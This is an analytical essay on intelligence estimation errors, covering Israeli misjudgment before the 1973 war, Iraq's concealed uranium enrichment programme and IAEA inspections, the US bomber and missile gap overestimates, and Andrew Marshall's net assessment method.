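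So the Israeli judgment about intentions rested on a judgment about capability, which was wrong because it took "win" to mean defeating the Israeli army or retaking the Sinai. Egypt could do neither, as the rest of the war showed, but Sadat's plan did not depend on them.

The fighting on 8 October gives some idea of how much of the failure would have remained if Israel had been warned in time. Two days into the war, reserves had reached the front. Israeli intelligence estimated that 400 Egyptian tanks had crossed the canal, when about 800 had, and that morning the southern command reported that the Egyptian army was about to collapse. A reserve division with 183 tanks then attacked the bridgeheads. By evening it had about 100 working tanks and had gained nothing. The attack was badly organised, which makes it an imperfect test. Battalions of about 25 tanks went in separately, only four artillery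 pieces supported the whole division, and most of the air force was busy on the Golan. Still, commanders who respected the Egyptian infantry would have been less likely to attack in this way. *October 12, 1973* (Matania and Seri-Levy, 2024) describes confusion as late as 12 October among senior Israelis who had realised that they might not be able to defeat the Egyptian army at all.

With the promised 48 hours of warning, Israel could have brought up its reserves and bombed the missile sites before the crossing, which might then have gone very differently. Even allowing for the lack of warning, Israel underestimated how fast Egypt could get an army over the canal and how well that army could hold a shallow strip of desert under the cover of its missiles.

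### How Israeli forces adapted

Meir Finkel, an Israeli officer and military historian, argues in *On Flexibility* (2011) that armies cannot rely on predicting new weapons and methods, and should prepare to recover from them quickly. Israeli tank crews adapted to the Sagger missile in only a few days. The missile took 20 to 30 seconds to reach its maximum range, and its operator had to guide it all the way. Each formation therefore assigned one tank to watch for launches and warn the others, so they could take cover or fire at the launch point to distract the operator. The CIA found that the best results came from the old practice of sending infantry and tanks forward together. Bar adds that Israeli intelligence also recovered quickly because it already knew this enemy and could switch on sources it had held back before the war.

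The air force found it harder to adapt. On 10 October it gave up attacking the bridges, and its loss rate on the Egyptian front fell to 0.29 aircraft per 100 sorties for the rest of the war. Pilots learned to cope with the defences by staying above 10,000 feet, but from that height, and while dodging missiles, they bombed much less accurately, so the air force did not regain its usefulness to the army.

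Israel's army did more than its pilots to clear the missile defences. On the night of 15 October, Israeli troops began to cross the canal near the Great Bitter Lake, and over the following days ground forces destroyed many of the missile sites that had kept Israeli aircraft away. Israeli air activity peaked between 18 and 22 October. The Egyptians were slow to understand the crossing. On 18 October, as a second Israeli armoured division was moving over, Cairo radio was still saying that seven Israeli tanks had crossed and withdrawn. The first Israeli tanks had split into small columns, and the CIA suggests that Egyptian commanders may have mistaken reports of about ten different groups for repeated sightings of one or two.

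## Iraq's uranium programme and the inspectors who visited declared sites

Iraq hid its nuclear weapons programme far better than Egypt hid its preparations to cross the canal, although much of the early work took place at a site that international inspectors visited twice a year. The programme ran from the early 1980s until the Gulf War of 1991, when a US-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait. Davis and Kay, who served on the inspection teams that uncovered the programme after the war, put its cost at $5 billion to $10 billion and its staff at about 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (1992).

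Iraq had earlier bought reactors, which can produce plutonium for nuclear weapons. In June 1981 Israel bombed the largest of them, Osirak. Davis and Kay could not establish what Iraq had meant to do with it, but Iraqi officials told the inspectors that the attack had led them to start enriching uranium in secret. Enriched uranium can also be used in weapons, and the plants that make it are easier to disperse and hide than a large reactor.

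### A method that the United States had abandoned

Enrichment raises the share of the lighter, rarer kind of uranium atom. In the electromagnetic method, charged uranium atoms pass through a magnetic field, which bends the path of the lighter ones more. American scientists built machines called calutrons to do this during the Second World War for the Manhattan Project, which made the first atomic bombs. The United States gave up this inefficient method once it had a better one. According to the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*, neither the Americans nor the Russians believed any country would choose it for a bomb programme.

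Export controls focused on more modern methods, especially the gas centrifuge, which needs unusual materials and machines. The little Western intelligence knew before the war also pointed to centrifuges. The electromagnetic method used more ordinary goods that no export rule covered at the time. Davis and Kay leave open whether the quantities Iraq bought should have made analysts suspicious anyway.

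The controls seem to have influenced Iraq's choice. Its scientists considered another method, gaseous diffusion, more than once and rejected it, partly because they expected the purchases to attract attention. A state that knows which routes others are watching has a reason to take a different one, so analysts can't assume that the routes they neglect are unlikely. But Iraq also chose its method because it had cheap electricity to spare and its engineers were confident they could master the technology.

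American experts had rejected the method because it was costly and concluded that nobody else would use it, but a government with oil money and few alternatives could accept the cost. The technology had also improved since 1945. Davis and Kay say that Iraqi engineers used modern computer controls to make the process more reliable, and that outside experts had not allowed for such gains. Even after inspectors began to find the evidence, some specialists had trouble believing that Iraq had invested so much in the method. American experts had reacted similarly to the Alfa submarine's liquid-metal reactor.

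The experts' doubts had some basis. When the war began, only a small part of the equipment planned for the main plant was running, and it had produced a little uranium far below weapons grade. Davis and Kay did not know whether the full plant would have worked as designed, though they estimated that Iraq was 18 to 30 months away from having enough material for a bomb. Analysts clearly underestimated the size of the effort, but it is less clear how badly they underestimated what it would have produced.

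The unfamiliar method explains only part of the failure. Iraq was working on centrifuges at the same time, and it had easily obtained large amounts of controlled equipment from Western suppliers. Davis and Kay suggest that politics also contributed to it, since the United States had favoured Iraq in its war with Iran during the 1980s.

### What the inspectors were allowed to check

The inspectors who visited Iraq before 1991 worked for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that checks whether states are diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons. Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. It therefore had to declare its nuclear material and let the IAEA confirm that none was missing. These checks, called safeguards, covered the declared material rather than everything that happened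 at a site.

At Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research centre, the inspectors saw two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store. Thorne (1992), in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*, says these areas took up little more than a quarter of the site. Iraqi engineers developed their electromagnetic equipment in other buildings there, so an inspector could count all the declared fuel correctly without learning anything about those buildings.

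A clean report from such an inspection was therefore very weak evidence that Iraq had no hidden programme. Suppose an analyst put the chance of a hidden programme at 20%, and the inspectors had a 5% chance of noticing it if it existed. After a visit that found nothing, the analyst should still have put the chance at about 19%.

After the war, the first inspection team soon located most of the declared material, although the Iraqis had moved some of it during the bombing and buried it on farmland. But Iraq had also secretly made a few grams of plutonium in a declared reactor, and inspectors had failed to detect this even though the reactor was within their remit. The amount was far too small for a weapon.

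The IAEA had the authority to request special inspections beyond the declared material, but had never used it. According to Davis and Kay, there was no record of any treaty member asking for such an inspection in Iraq or supplying information that would justify one. IAEA directors also had a policy of not working with intelligence agencies, so American or British officials who suspected something had no easy way to tell the inspectors. Baute (2004), in *Timeline Iraq*, blames the general assumption among governments at the time that states which had joined the treaty would keep their promise. Baute ran the IAEA's Iraq office and had an interest in defending the agency, but Davis and Kay's account supports him on this point.

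### How the programme came to light

The first clue came partly by chance, when an American aircraft diverted from another mission during the war fired a few rockets at the largest building at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad. Analysts thought the site might be a centrifuge plant or a missile factory. Reconnaissance then showed hundreds of people carrying equipment out of the building. The coalition concluded that the site was important and destroyed it, along with an identical set of buildings 500 kilometres away at Ash Sharqat, without knowing what either site was for.

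In April 1991 the UN Security Council required Iraq to declare all its material for nuclear weapons and the facilities for making it, and gave inspectors the right to go anywhere. Iraq's declaration of 27 April left out Tarmiya, Ash Sharqat and the weapons design centre at Al Atheer, according to an IAEA text kept by the Federation of American Scientists.

An early aim of the new inspections was to trace a suspected centrifuge programme. When a team reached Tuwaitha in May, it found that the Iraqis had stripped the bombed buildings, wrecked some further and scattered rubble from elsewhere over the remains. At Tarmiya, which Iraq described as a transformer factory, the team saw nothing that looked like centrifuge or missile work. But the site's enormous electricity supply and large number of identical electrical cabinets did not fit a transformer factory either.

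Two further pieces of evidence soon explained what the team had seen. An Iraqi defector said he had worked as an electrical engineer on a huge electromagnetic enrichment project. Reconnaissance photographs showed that, as soon as the inspectors left, Iraqis had dug up large metal discs near Tuwaitha and taken them away. The discs turned out to be magnets. People who had worked on the American calutrons in the 1940s studied the first team's pictures of Tarmiya, and the programme became much clearer.

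In June a second team, led by Kay, tried to find the magnets. Iraqi guards kept the inspectors out of one military camp for three days, and by the time they got in, it was empty. On 28 June they arrived at another camp, near Fallujah, without warning. While the guards argued at the gate, two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw about a hundred trucks leaving from the back. Colleagues chased the convoy and photographed its cargo, although Iraqi security men shot at them. Iraq declared its enrichment work on 7 July.

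Iraq continued to deny that it had been designing a weapon until September, when another team led by Kay seized documents in central Baghdad. Iraqi forces then held the team in a car park for four days. The inspectors had found the programme's procurement and personnel records in a building across the street from hotels that their colleagues had used for months.

### Two nuclear targets before the war and 21 sites after it

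On 16 January 1991, just before the air campaign began, the coalition's target list included two nuclear sites, Tuwaitha and a uranium mine at Al Qaim. By the end of the war it included eight. The US Defense Intelligence Agency judged that five of these were destroyed, two were damaged and one was still working, which looked like a nearly complete success. By the end of October, inspectors had identified 21 facilities involved in the programme. Thorne's lists, which go up to January 1992, include 19 separate places, only two of which were on the original target list.

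Seven targets is 88% of eight but only a third of 21. The 88% measured success only against sites the planners knew about, so it could look good however many they had missed.

These counts exaggerate how little the coalition knew, however, because a target list need not include every known site, and some of the 21 facilities played minor roles. Analysts had also found some of the buildings but misjudged their purpose. Tarmiya and Ash Sharqat were already in American target files, but analysts did not know they were nuclear sites. Aircraft attacked Ash Sharqat as a suspected missile facility. They never attacked the centrifuge site at Furat, which the Pentagon had taken for a general industrial plant, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iraq Nuclear Site Never Hit, U.S. Says* (1991).

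American analysts were also right that Iraq did not yet have a working bomb, but they found it harder to say when it would. American designers tried to make a weapon explode with very close to its intended force, while Iraqi designers might have accepted a much less predictable explosion and could have had a bomb ready sooner than American standards suggested.

### The Additional Protocol

In 1997 the IAEA adopted the Additional Protocol, which a state can add to its existing safeguards agreement. According to NTI's *IAEA Additional Protocol* (2021), a state that accepts it must tell the agency about its nuclear fuel research and any sensitive nuclear technology it makes or exports, and must let inspectors check. It must also give inspectors multiple-entry visas valid for at least a year, which makes it harder to delay an inspection with paperwork.

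Baute argues that, with these powers, inspectors would have prevented most of what Iraq did in the undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha. That seems likely, because inspectors already visited the site twice a year. It is less certain that they would have found Tarmiya or Ash Sharqat, because someone would first have had to give them a reason to look there.

Inspectors also began to use environmental sampling, in which they wipe a cloth over a surface and a laboratory analyses the particles it picks up. Baute calls this one of the most effective tools in nuclear inspection. It can detect traces of enriched uranium whichever method produced them, so inspectors don't have to guess the method in advance. But they do have to take the sample from the right place, and the technique can't reveal design work done on computers or in tests that use no nuclear material.

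The IAEA also studies satellite photographs, trade records and information from governments. These can suggest where to look, but Baute found them far from enough to establish what was happening in Iraq while inspectors were absent.

All of this still depends on the state's consent, because the Protocol doesn't bind a state until it is in force there, even if the state has signed it. At the end of 2024, 137 states had both a full safeguards agreement and the Protocol in force, and 47 had only the agreement, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*. The IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* (2024) shows that Algeria signed in 2018 but had not brought its Protocol into force by the end of 2024. A state can also stop cooperating. Iran told the agency that it would no longer apply the Protocol's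 provisions from 23 February 2021, according to a timeline by the broadcaster KVIA.

Even the older, narrower inspections may have some value. Alex Bollfrass, who compared Cold War intelligence estimates with what states were doing, writes in Good Authority that estimates tended to be more accurate where inspections were stricter. He thinks inspectors who check only the accounts of declared sites still make secret work much harder to hide. Iraq still hid its programme, but it had to build its main plants away from Tuwaitha.

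### The overestimate of 2002 and 2003

During the 1990s the inspectors dismantled Iraq's nuclear programme. By December 1998 the IAEA considered that no key nuclear disarmament issues remained, according to a text published by the Acronym Institute. The inspectors left that month, just before American and British air strikes, and did not return for almost four years.

In 2002 American intelligence agencies concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Inspectors returned in November. On 7 March 2003, after 247 inspections at 147 sites, the head of the IAEA told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme, though he asked for more time. The United States and its allies invaded later that month, and the search after the invasion found no stockpiles and no revived nuclear programme. David Kay, who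 had helped to expose the real programme in 1991 and who first led the search, later said "We were all wrong" about the prewar estimates.

One explanation is that analysts who had missed so much before 1991 overcorrected, which would be understandable. In 1992 Davis and Kay had written that Iraq would probably restart its programme "if left alone", and after 1998 no inspectors were there to watch it. Newswise's *How Close Is Iraq to Getting the Bomb* (2002) reported that experts were still worried about questions left open in 1998, including two bomb designs that Iraq had never handed over, according to a watchdog group that got its information from defectors. Inspectors had been able to check a defector's story in 1991, and he was right. But as Baute points out, nobody in 2002 could test on the ground whether a source had exaggerated or invented a story.

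Iraq's behaviour gave analysts another reason for suspicion. Britain's Iraq Inquiry quotes a passage describing "persistent Iraqi efforts to frustrate, deceive and intimidate inspectors". In 1991 Iraq destroyed equipment and documents without supervision, which later made it harder to prove they were gone. It was still making new admissions in 1995, after the former head of its weapons programmes left the country. An analyst could have distrusted Iraq because of this record without being embarrassed by the earlier miss.

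The timing also suggests that overcorrection doesn't fully explain the 2002 overestimate. Memories of 1991 were freshest in the years just afterwards, yet Baute says that by 1998 the IAEA and the governments helping it had an accurate picture of Iraq's nuclear programme. The overestimate came after inspections stopped. Baute thinks that, without regular findings from the ground, people accepted worst-case readings of vague intelligence too readily. He adds that many officials who knew the case had moved on, and that national analysts can come under political pressure. The 2002 estimate also based some uncertain judgments on others, which made it less reliable.

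A bad surprise does not seem to be enough to make analysts overestimate the next threat. Bollfrass found that, since the 1960s, underestimates of nuclear programmes had been ten times as common as overestimates, and he treats Iraq in 2003 as a major exception. His count does not cover the bomber and missile gaps of the 1950s, when Americans overestimated Soviet forces. Still, American analysts also underestimated Pakistan and North Korea.

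The earlier miss probably did more harm by discrediting inspections. Baute complains that people kept citing the weak safeguards of the 1980s as proof that the IAEA could not give reliable assurance. Suppose an analyst in early 2003 thought it 80% likely that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme. If the new inspections had an 80% chance of finding such a programme, their failure to find one should have lowered that figure to about 44%. But if the analyst assumed they were no better than the old visits to Tuwaitha, with a 5% chance of noticing anything, it would have stayed at about 79%.

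## The bomber and missile gaps: when estimates were too high

The United States had made large overestimates before it misjudged Iraq in 2002. In the mid-1950s, American intelligence agencies expected the Soviet Union to build hundreds of bombers that could reach the United States, but it built far fewer. From late 1957, the agencies expected hundreds of Soviet intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), though the Soviets had almost none ready to fire at the time. Americans called these supposed Soviet leads the bomber gap and the missile gap.

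Americans knew the Soviet weapons existed because they had watched the bombers fly and tracked the missile tests by radar. But they didn't know how many there were or how fast the number would grow, so they filled in the missing figures with assumptions.

### How an air show became 700 bombers

The bomber that caused the alarm was a four-engined jet that NATO called the Bison. At an air display in Moscow on 13 July 1955, American attachés counted 28 of them, in formations of ten, nine and nine. Air Force Intelligence reasoned that the Soviets must have built about twice as many as they showed. According to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, the Soviets had apparently flown the same ten aircraft around more than once, and those ten were probably all the Bisons they had. If so, the Air Force's figure was more than five times the real number. But the journalist Fred Kaplan, in a chapter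 reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, says nobody has ever confirmed the story.

The air show mainly seemed to confirm a calculation that the analysts were already making. Kaplan describes the steps:

- They worked out the floor space of the Fili plant in Moscow, which built all the Bisons, from German aerial photographs taken during the Second World War. Attachés reported any extensions.
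- They assumed that the plant used this space as efficiently as possible and ran two shifts.
- They applied the "learning curve", a rule from American aircraft companies for how fast output grows as workers gain experience.
- They assumed that the Soviets would open a second plant once Fili reached its peak.

This gave an estimate of about 500 bombers by the early 1960s. American targeting studies had found that the Soviets would need about that many to destroy the targets analysts thought they wanted to hit. The match made the estimate more convincing, although the targeting studies rested on an American guess about Soviet aims.

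The national estimate of March 1956 put the Soviet force at about 75 heavy bombers and forecast 700 by mid-1959, including 400 Bisons and 300 propeller-driven Bears. Its drafters admitted that the evidence was incomplete and that they were relying partly on their own judgment of what Soviet leaders would consider necessary. Two years earlier, before the air show, estimators had expected only about 100 jet heavy bombers by mid-1959, which was much closer to the actual number.

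Edward Proctor's economists at the CIA found the mistake by studying the bombers' tail numbers. They saw numbers ending in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but none ending in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. They concluded that the plant built Bisons in batches of five, while the Air Force had assumed ten. The Air Force replied that the sample was too small. Halving the batch size would have cut the forecast from 400 Bisons to 200, still more than twice the number the Soviets ever built, so the forecast must have contained other errors too.

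Photographs from U-2 spy planes, which began flying over the Soviet Union in 1956, also helped to bring the estimates down. *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster* shows that in 1957 the agencies expected the Soviets to have 400–600 heavy bombers and tankers in 1960, and that a year later they expected 100–200. The Soviets never had more than about 150 heavy bombers and 50 tankers, according to Garthoff's retrospective, *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*.

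### How a test missile became 500 launchers

The Soviets announced their first successful ICBM test in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October. Until then, American estimators had expected the first operational Soviet ICBMs in 1960 or 1961, which was about right. After Sputnik they changed the estimate to 1958 or 1959. In December 1957 they forecast 100 missiles by mid-1959 and up to 500 by mid-1961.

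Kaplan argues that Air Force Intelligence kept the old figure of 500 and replaced "bombers" with "ICBMs". Whether or not they copied it that directly, the analysts had no solid evidence for the number. By 1958 they had U-2 photographs of missile factories. They repeated the bomber calculation, with floor space, a learning curve and extra plants, and got much the same answer.

The missile tests were evidence against the forecast. By the summer of 1958 the CIA had counted only six Soviet ICBM tests, and then the Soviets stopped testing for a long time. The Air Force thought the Soviets had solved their problems and were already deploying the missile, while the CIA, Army and Navy thought they had run into trouble. Thomas Lanphier, who worked for the company that made America's Atlas missile, pointed out that his firm needed at least twenty tests before it could call a missile reliable. By that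 standard, the forecast could be right only if the CIA had missed many tests. Lanphier believed it had, but the forecast was wrong.

American experience was a good guide in this case because both countries were building ICBMs, and both had to test them and build launch sites. Proctor and a colleague, Roland Inlow, also used information from American contractors to estimate what a force of 500 missiles would require. Inlow's estimate included up to 500,000 construction workers, and nobody had seen any sign of them. Relying on American practice misled the experts who doubted the Alfa submarine because they were judging a welding method that no American yard used.

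U-2s had not photographed large parts of the Soviet Union, so the lack of evidence did not settle the argument. In early 1960 a working group examined about 95 suspected launch locations and could confirm only the known test range at Tyuratam. The August 1960 estimate, which appears in the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, stated that there was no direct evidence of the production rate and no positively identified operational site. The CIA director still favoured a forecast of 400 launchers by mid-1963. The Army's intelligence chief objected that setting aside negative evidence led to "unrealistic over-estimation".

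The Soviets had so few ICBMs because their first, the SS-6, flew well but was impractical as a weapon. It could not hold its very cold fuel for long, and each site needed a huge amount of support equipment. Soviet leaders apparently decided in about 1958 to deploy only a handful and wait for a smaller missile. The tests had correctly shown that the SS-6 could fly the distance, but they gave little evidence of whether anyone would want hundreds of them. A high score on an AI benchmark can similarly overstate how useful a model will be.

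The table gives the main forecasts of operational ICBM launchers, with the later known numbers from Bird and Bird in the last row.

| Date of estimate | Mid-1961 | Mid-1962 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | up to 500 | — | — |
| February 1960 | 140–200 | 250–350 | 350–450 |
| August 1960 | — | — | 200–700, depending on the agency |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | 100–200 | 150–300 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 (at the time of writing) | — | 75–125 |
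| Later known number | 4 | 38 | 91 |

The forecasts were of missiles ready to fire, and American planners used them that way, so they can reasonably be treated as estimates of capability, though this is open to question. In January 1960 the defence secretary, Thomas Gates, told Congress that there was no missile gap, because analysts now looked at what the Soviets intended to do instead of what they could do. Senators demanded to know why the basis for the estimates had changed. The Soviet Union might have been able to build several hundred missiles if it had given up enough else, so the analysts may have been less wrong about its industry than about its forces.

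### What the satellites could see

The Soviets shot down a U-2 on 1 May 1960, which ended the flights over their territory. The CIA's Corona satellite had its first full success that August, and that one mission brought back more usable photography of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights. The early pictures were blurry, but they improved, and by the summer of 1961 analysts could identify ICBM sites under construction because the sites looked like the launch areas at Tyuratam.

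To disprove the missile gap, the analysts had to show that possible missile sites were empty, but they never had complete coverage. According to the September estimate, which the State Department later published as *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), they had good coverage of just over half of the areas where ICBMs were most likely. If the Soviets had scattered ten finished complexes at random over those areas, the chance that all ten lay in the unseen half would have been 1 in 2¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. The Soviets did not choose sites at random, so the true chance was higher, but a large hidden force had become hard to believe in. Many suspected areas turned out to be empty. The analysts also found two possible complexes, at Yoshkar-Ola and Kostroma, where they had not suspected any.

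Reports from Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, supported the photographs. He had said in the spring that the missile gap was a hoax and that Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, was bluffing. On 6 September the CIA warned, in a memorandum published by the State Department, that its June figure of 50–100 launchers was "probably too high". The new estimate, of 21 September, was 10–25. Even this was too high, but the estimate's forecast of 75–125 for mid-1963 was right. Air Force Intelligence dissented, estimating about 50 launchers in mid-1961.

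Satellite photographs worked so well here partly because the weapon was familiar. Analysts knew what an ICBM site looked like, and the missiles of the time needed large sites. Thirty years later, analysts could see the buildings at Tarmiya in Iraq just as clearly but did not recognise them as a uranium enrichment plant.

### Budgets and "over insurance"

The Air Force had a direct interest in high estimates of Soviet bombers and missiles, which strengthened the case for American ones and for a larger share of the defence budget. In August 1960 Air Force Intelligence forecast 700 Soviet launchers by mid-1963. Some officers at Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bomber force, went further and claimed that the Soviets were hiding missiles in barn silos and medieval monasteries, a claim that photographs of empty fields could not refute.

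The Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for money, so they had an interest in low estimates. They forecast 200 launchers, more than twice the real number but the closest of the three forecasts. Others discounted it partly because the motive was so obvious. Navy Intelligence also had a poor reputation because its chief had refused for years to believe that the Soviets had tested an atomic bomb. Budget interests explain quite well why the services disagreed, but not why every agency's estimate was too high, including that of the CIA, which had no missiles or bombers to pay for.

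Garthoff's second reason is that analysts leaned towards the most threatening plausible case when the evidence was thin. They thought this was prudent because an underestimate could lead to defeat, while an overestimate would "only bring over insurance".

Planning for a high number makes some sense. If being one missile short is nine times as bad as having one too many, a planner should prepare for a number that has a 90% chance of being high enough. But that planning figure will usually be well above the most likely number. The problem is worse if analysts are cautious at every step. If three independent assumptions each have a one-in-ten chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is one in a thousand. An analyst who assumes full use of the factory, a second shift and a second plant can easily end up with a number far beyond any reasonable worst case.

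The high estimates also did harm. According to Time's *Defense Airplane Slowdown*, the defence secretary, Charles Wilson, raised the production goal for the B-52 bomber from 17 a month to 20, then later cut it to 15, saying that intelligence had overrated Soviet production. Actual B-52 output had been only about six a month when he raised the goal, so the direct waste was probably modest. The missile gap did more damage. Pressure to resolve it led to the U-2 flight that the Soviets shot down. At the RAND Corporation, which advised the Air Force, strategists thought they were being cautious when they tested their conclusions against attacks by 150 or 250 missiles. They did not know that some agencies expected only 50. Missile counts alone also can't show how the two forces would fare against each other, which is the subject of net assessment. Garthoff adds that American analysts treated the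 Soviet threat as fixed and rarely considered that an American build-up might cause the Soviets to build more.

### Why the same analysts also guessed too low

In the same estimates, analysts undercounted Soviet weapons that could reach Europe and Asia but were less of a threat to the United States. This suggests that caution and budgets did not always push estimates up. From 1954 to early 1957, analysts expected the Soviet force of medium jet bombers to level off at about 700, but by 1960 it was more than twice that size. In 1960 they thought the Soviets wanted 250 launchers for medium- and intermediate-range missiles, but the Soviets eventually deployed 709.

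These were familiar weapons too. Garthoff blames mirror-imaging. American planners cared most about the intercontinental balance and thought of Europe and Asia as "peripheral", but the Soviets faced NATO nuclear forces near their borders. In a 1963 estimate, American analysts admitted to "difficulty understanding the Soviet rationale" for so many shorter-range weapons.

After 1961 the ICBM forecasts became too low as well. By then satellites gave an accurate count of the missiles in place, but analysts still had to guess how many more the Soviets would build. They assumed the Soviets wanted only enough to deter an attack. In 1964 they forecast 400–700 launchers for mid-1970, and even the Air Force forecast only 600–900. The actual number was 1,371.

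Familiarity with a weapon does not predict whether analysts will overestimate or underestimate it. In the bomber and missile gaps, analysts had to guess how many bombers and missiles the Soviets wanted, and that guess could be too high or too low. The Alfa's critics and the experts who ruled out electromagnetic enrichment in Iraq were asking whether a thing existed at all, and an analyst who answers "no" to that question can err only by underestimating. The Iraq estimate of 2002 looks more like the missile gap, since analysts assumed that Iraq would rebuild weapons programmes it had once had.

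Another difference is that Khrushchev wanted the Soviet Union to look stronger than it was, while Iraq in the 1980s and Egypt in 1973 wanted their enemies to think they were doing nothing unusual. In February 1959, Khrushchev announced that the Soviet Union had "organized the mass production" of ICBMs. That June, Proctor and Inlow accepted the claim as fact.

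## Net assessment: comparing forces in use instead of counting them

By the end of 1961, American analysts knew roughly how many ICBMs the Soviet Union had, but they couldn't tell from that number how a war would go. Andrew Marshall, an economist at the RAND Corporation, thought most military comparisons had this weakness. In *Problems of Estimating Military Power* (1966), he argued that analysts counted forces because nobody had a good way to estimate what the forces could do. In 1973 he became the first director of the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, which set out to judge how two sides' forces would fare in specific situations.

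### Power against whom, and where?

In the 1960s, analysts usually compared forces with tables of troops, divisions, bombers, ships and budgets. Marshall called such tables an "evasion of the problem". A country has military power only against a particular opponent in a particular contingency, by which he meant a place, a way the war starts and the technology available by then. An analyst therefore has to describe both sides' forces and work out how they would do against each other in each contingency.

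Geography alone can make a count of forces misleading. Marshall described an attempt to map how many military units the United States and China could each keep supplied in different parts of Asia. The line at which the two countries could support equal forces lay well inside the continent, even in difficult terrain such as India's northern frontier, although people often assumed that China would have the advantage anywhere near its borders.

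He also doubted that military power is transitive, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. Suppose country A has a strong navy and can blockade B, which depends on imports. B has a large army and can overrun its neighbour C. But C grows its own food and has enough coastal missiles to keep A's ships away, so A can do little to it. Any method that gives each country a single score will get at least one of these three matchups wrong.

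Equal forces don't guarantee a stalemate either. Marshall's example was 1940, when Germany quickly defeated French and British forces that were about as large and well equipped as its own. The available methods of calculation tended to assume that both sides handled their forces equally well. Marshall wanted a method that allowed for "the usual amount of human error, misguided doctrine, and stodgy planning", but he had none to offer.

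### Planners who copy and states that don't plan

Marshall thought military planners avoided these calculations by copying the enemy. If an opponent bought bombers, they tended to ask for more bombers, although air defences might have been a better answer. He called this the symmetry syndrome, and admitted he was exaggerating. Copying spared planners from having to predict how a battle would turn out, and let them spend their time on peacetime worries such as budgets and officers' careers.

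Negotiators showed the same habit at a 1958 conference on preventing surprise attack. The Western side wanted to monitor missiles and long-range bombers, the Soviets wanted to monitor ground forces in central Europe, and each tried to persuade the other. Marshall pointed out that the West could have offered to let the Soviets monitor Western ground forces in exchange for monitoring Soviet missiles. Nobody proposed this trade because negotiators assumed that both sides had to accept the same arrangement.

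The other half of Marshall's argument was about how states behave. He and a colleague, Joseph Loftus, had reconstructed how Soviet forces developed after 1945, and the history didn't fit the way American analysts usually explained a Soviet weapon, which was to work backwards to the doctrine or aim it must have served. The Soviets began their atomic weapons and missile programmes under Stalin, when discussion of doctrine had stagnated. In the mid-1950s they debated doctrine at length but changed their forces very little.

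Marshall concluded that analysts should treat the Soviet military as a set of competing organisations. A tank marshal who argued against spending more on rockets was probably speaking for the tank forces, not giving a considered view of modern war. In RAND's own planning games, players designed much tidier forces and scrapped old weapons much faster than real militaries did, which showed how misleading it could be to assume a single rational planner.

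Marshall warned that organisations simplify their decisions by ruling out options as impossible, often because of one bad experience. American experts soon did this with the Alfa submarine. Marshall's advice would not necessarily have corrected them, because an analyst who expected the Soviet Navy to behave like a cautious bureaucracy would have had another reason to doubt that it was building a titanium hull.

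### How the office worked

Marshall never gave his staff a fixed method. Barry Watts, who served two tours in the office, writes in *Analytic Criteria for Judgments, Decisions, and Assessments* (2017) that Marshall compared a net assessment to a doctoral dissertation, which has to contribute something new and can't be produced by formula. Many of his staff found this frustrating.

He did choose the subjects. By 1976 the four main ones, which the office called balances, were nuclear forces, central Europe, naval power, and military investment. He also suggested that an assessment begin with what each side was trying to achieve and how it stood, then cover long-term trends and the important differences between the sides, then the main uncertainties, and finally any emerging problems or opportunities.

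The asymmetries between the two sides were often the most useful part of the comparison. The Soviet Union spent heavily on defending its territory against bombers. The office asked whether a new American bomber, the B-1, would lead the Soviets to keep spending on air defence, a question that a planner matching weapon against weapon would not have asked.

The choice of measure mattered just as much. Between 1956 and 1970, the ratio of American to Soviet bombers and long-range missiles fell from 35 to 1 to slightly below 1 to 1. But in 1970 the American bombers and missiles still carried 2.7 times as many warheads.

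Paul Bracken, a Yale professor who worked with the office's practitioners for many years, stresses the value of combining information about both sides in one place. His *Net Assessment* (2006) gives an example from the 1950s. Soviet long-range bombers had such unreliable engines that few could have reached the United States, so even a correct count of them would have been misleading. Only a handful of intelligence officials knew about the engines, and secrecy rules prevented them from telling RAND, whose studies therefore overrated the Soviet threat.

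Bracken also recommends looking at periods much longer than a news cycle or a president's term. China's forces change little from year to year, but in the twenty years before he wrote, the number of its missiles facing Taiwan rose from almost none to more than 800.

Marshall wanted the work to be diagnostic. The staff would show where each side was strong, weak or inefficient, and leave policymakers to decide what to do. In principle, this protects the analysis from the kind of interest the Air Force had in high bomber and missile estimates.

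### Scoring the balance in Europe

NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, faced each other in central Europe with very different equipment. In the 1970s a US Army agency developed a method to reduce each army to one number. The method scored each weapon's effectiveness against a standard weapon of its type. A panel of officers and analysts then agreed on a weight for each type, so that a tank counted for far more than a rifle.

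For example, an American division might have 150 older M60A3 tanks, scored at 1.11 each, and 150 new M1 tanks, scored at 1.31 each. Their scores total 363, and multiplying by 94, the weight for tanks, gives 34,122 points. The table shows the whole division, using figures that Watts reproduces.

| Weapons | Number | Weight | Points | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 300 | 94 | 34,122 | 28% |
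| Anti-tank weapons | 699 | 73 | 25,573 | 21% |
| Infantry fighting vehicles | 228 | 71 | 16,188 | 13% |
| Armoured personnel carriers | 500 | 30 | 15,000 | 12% |
| Small arms | 2,295 | 4 | 10,089 | 8% |
| Artillery | 93 | 99 | 9,468 | 8% |
| Attack helicopters | 39 | 109 | 5,762 | 5% |
| Mortars | 95 | 55 | 5,151 | 4% |
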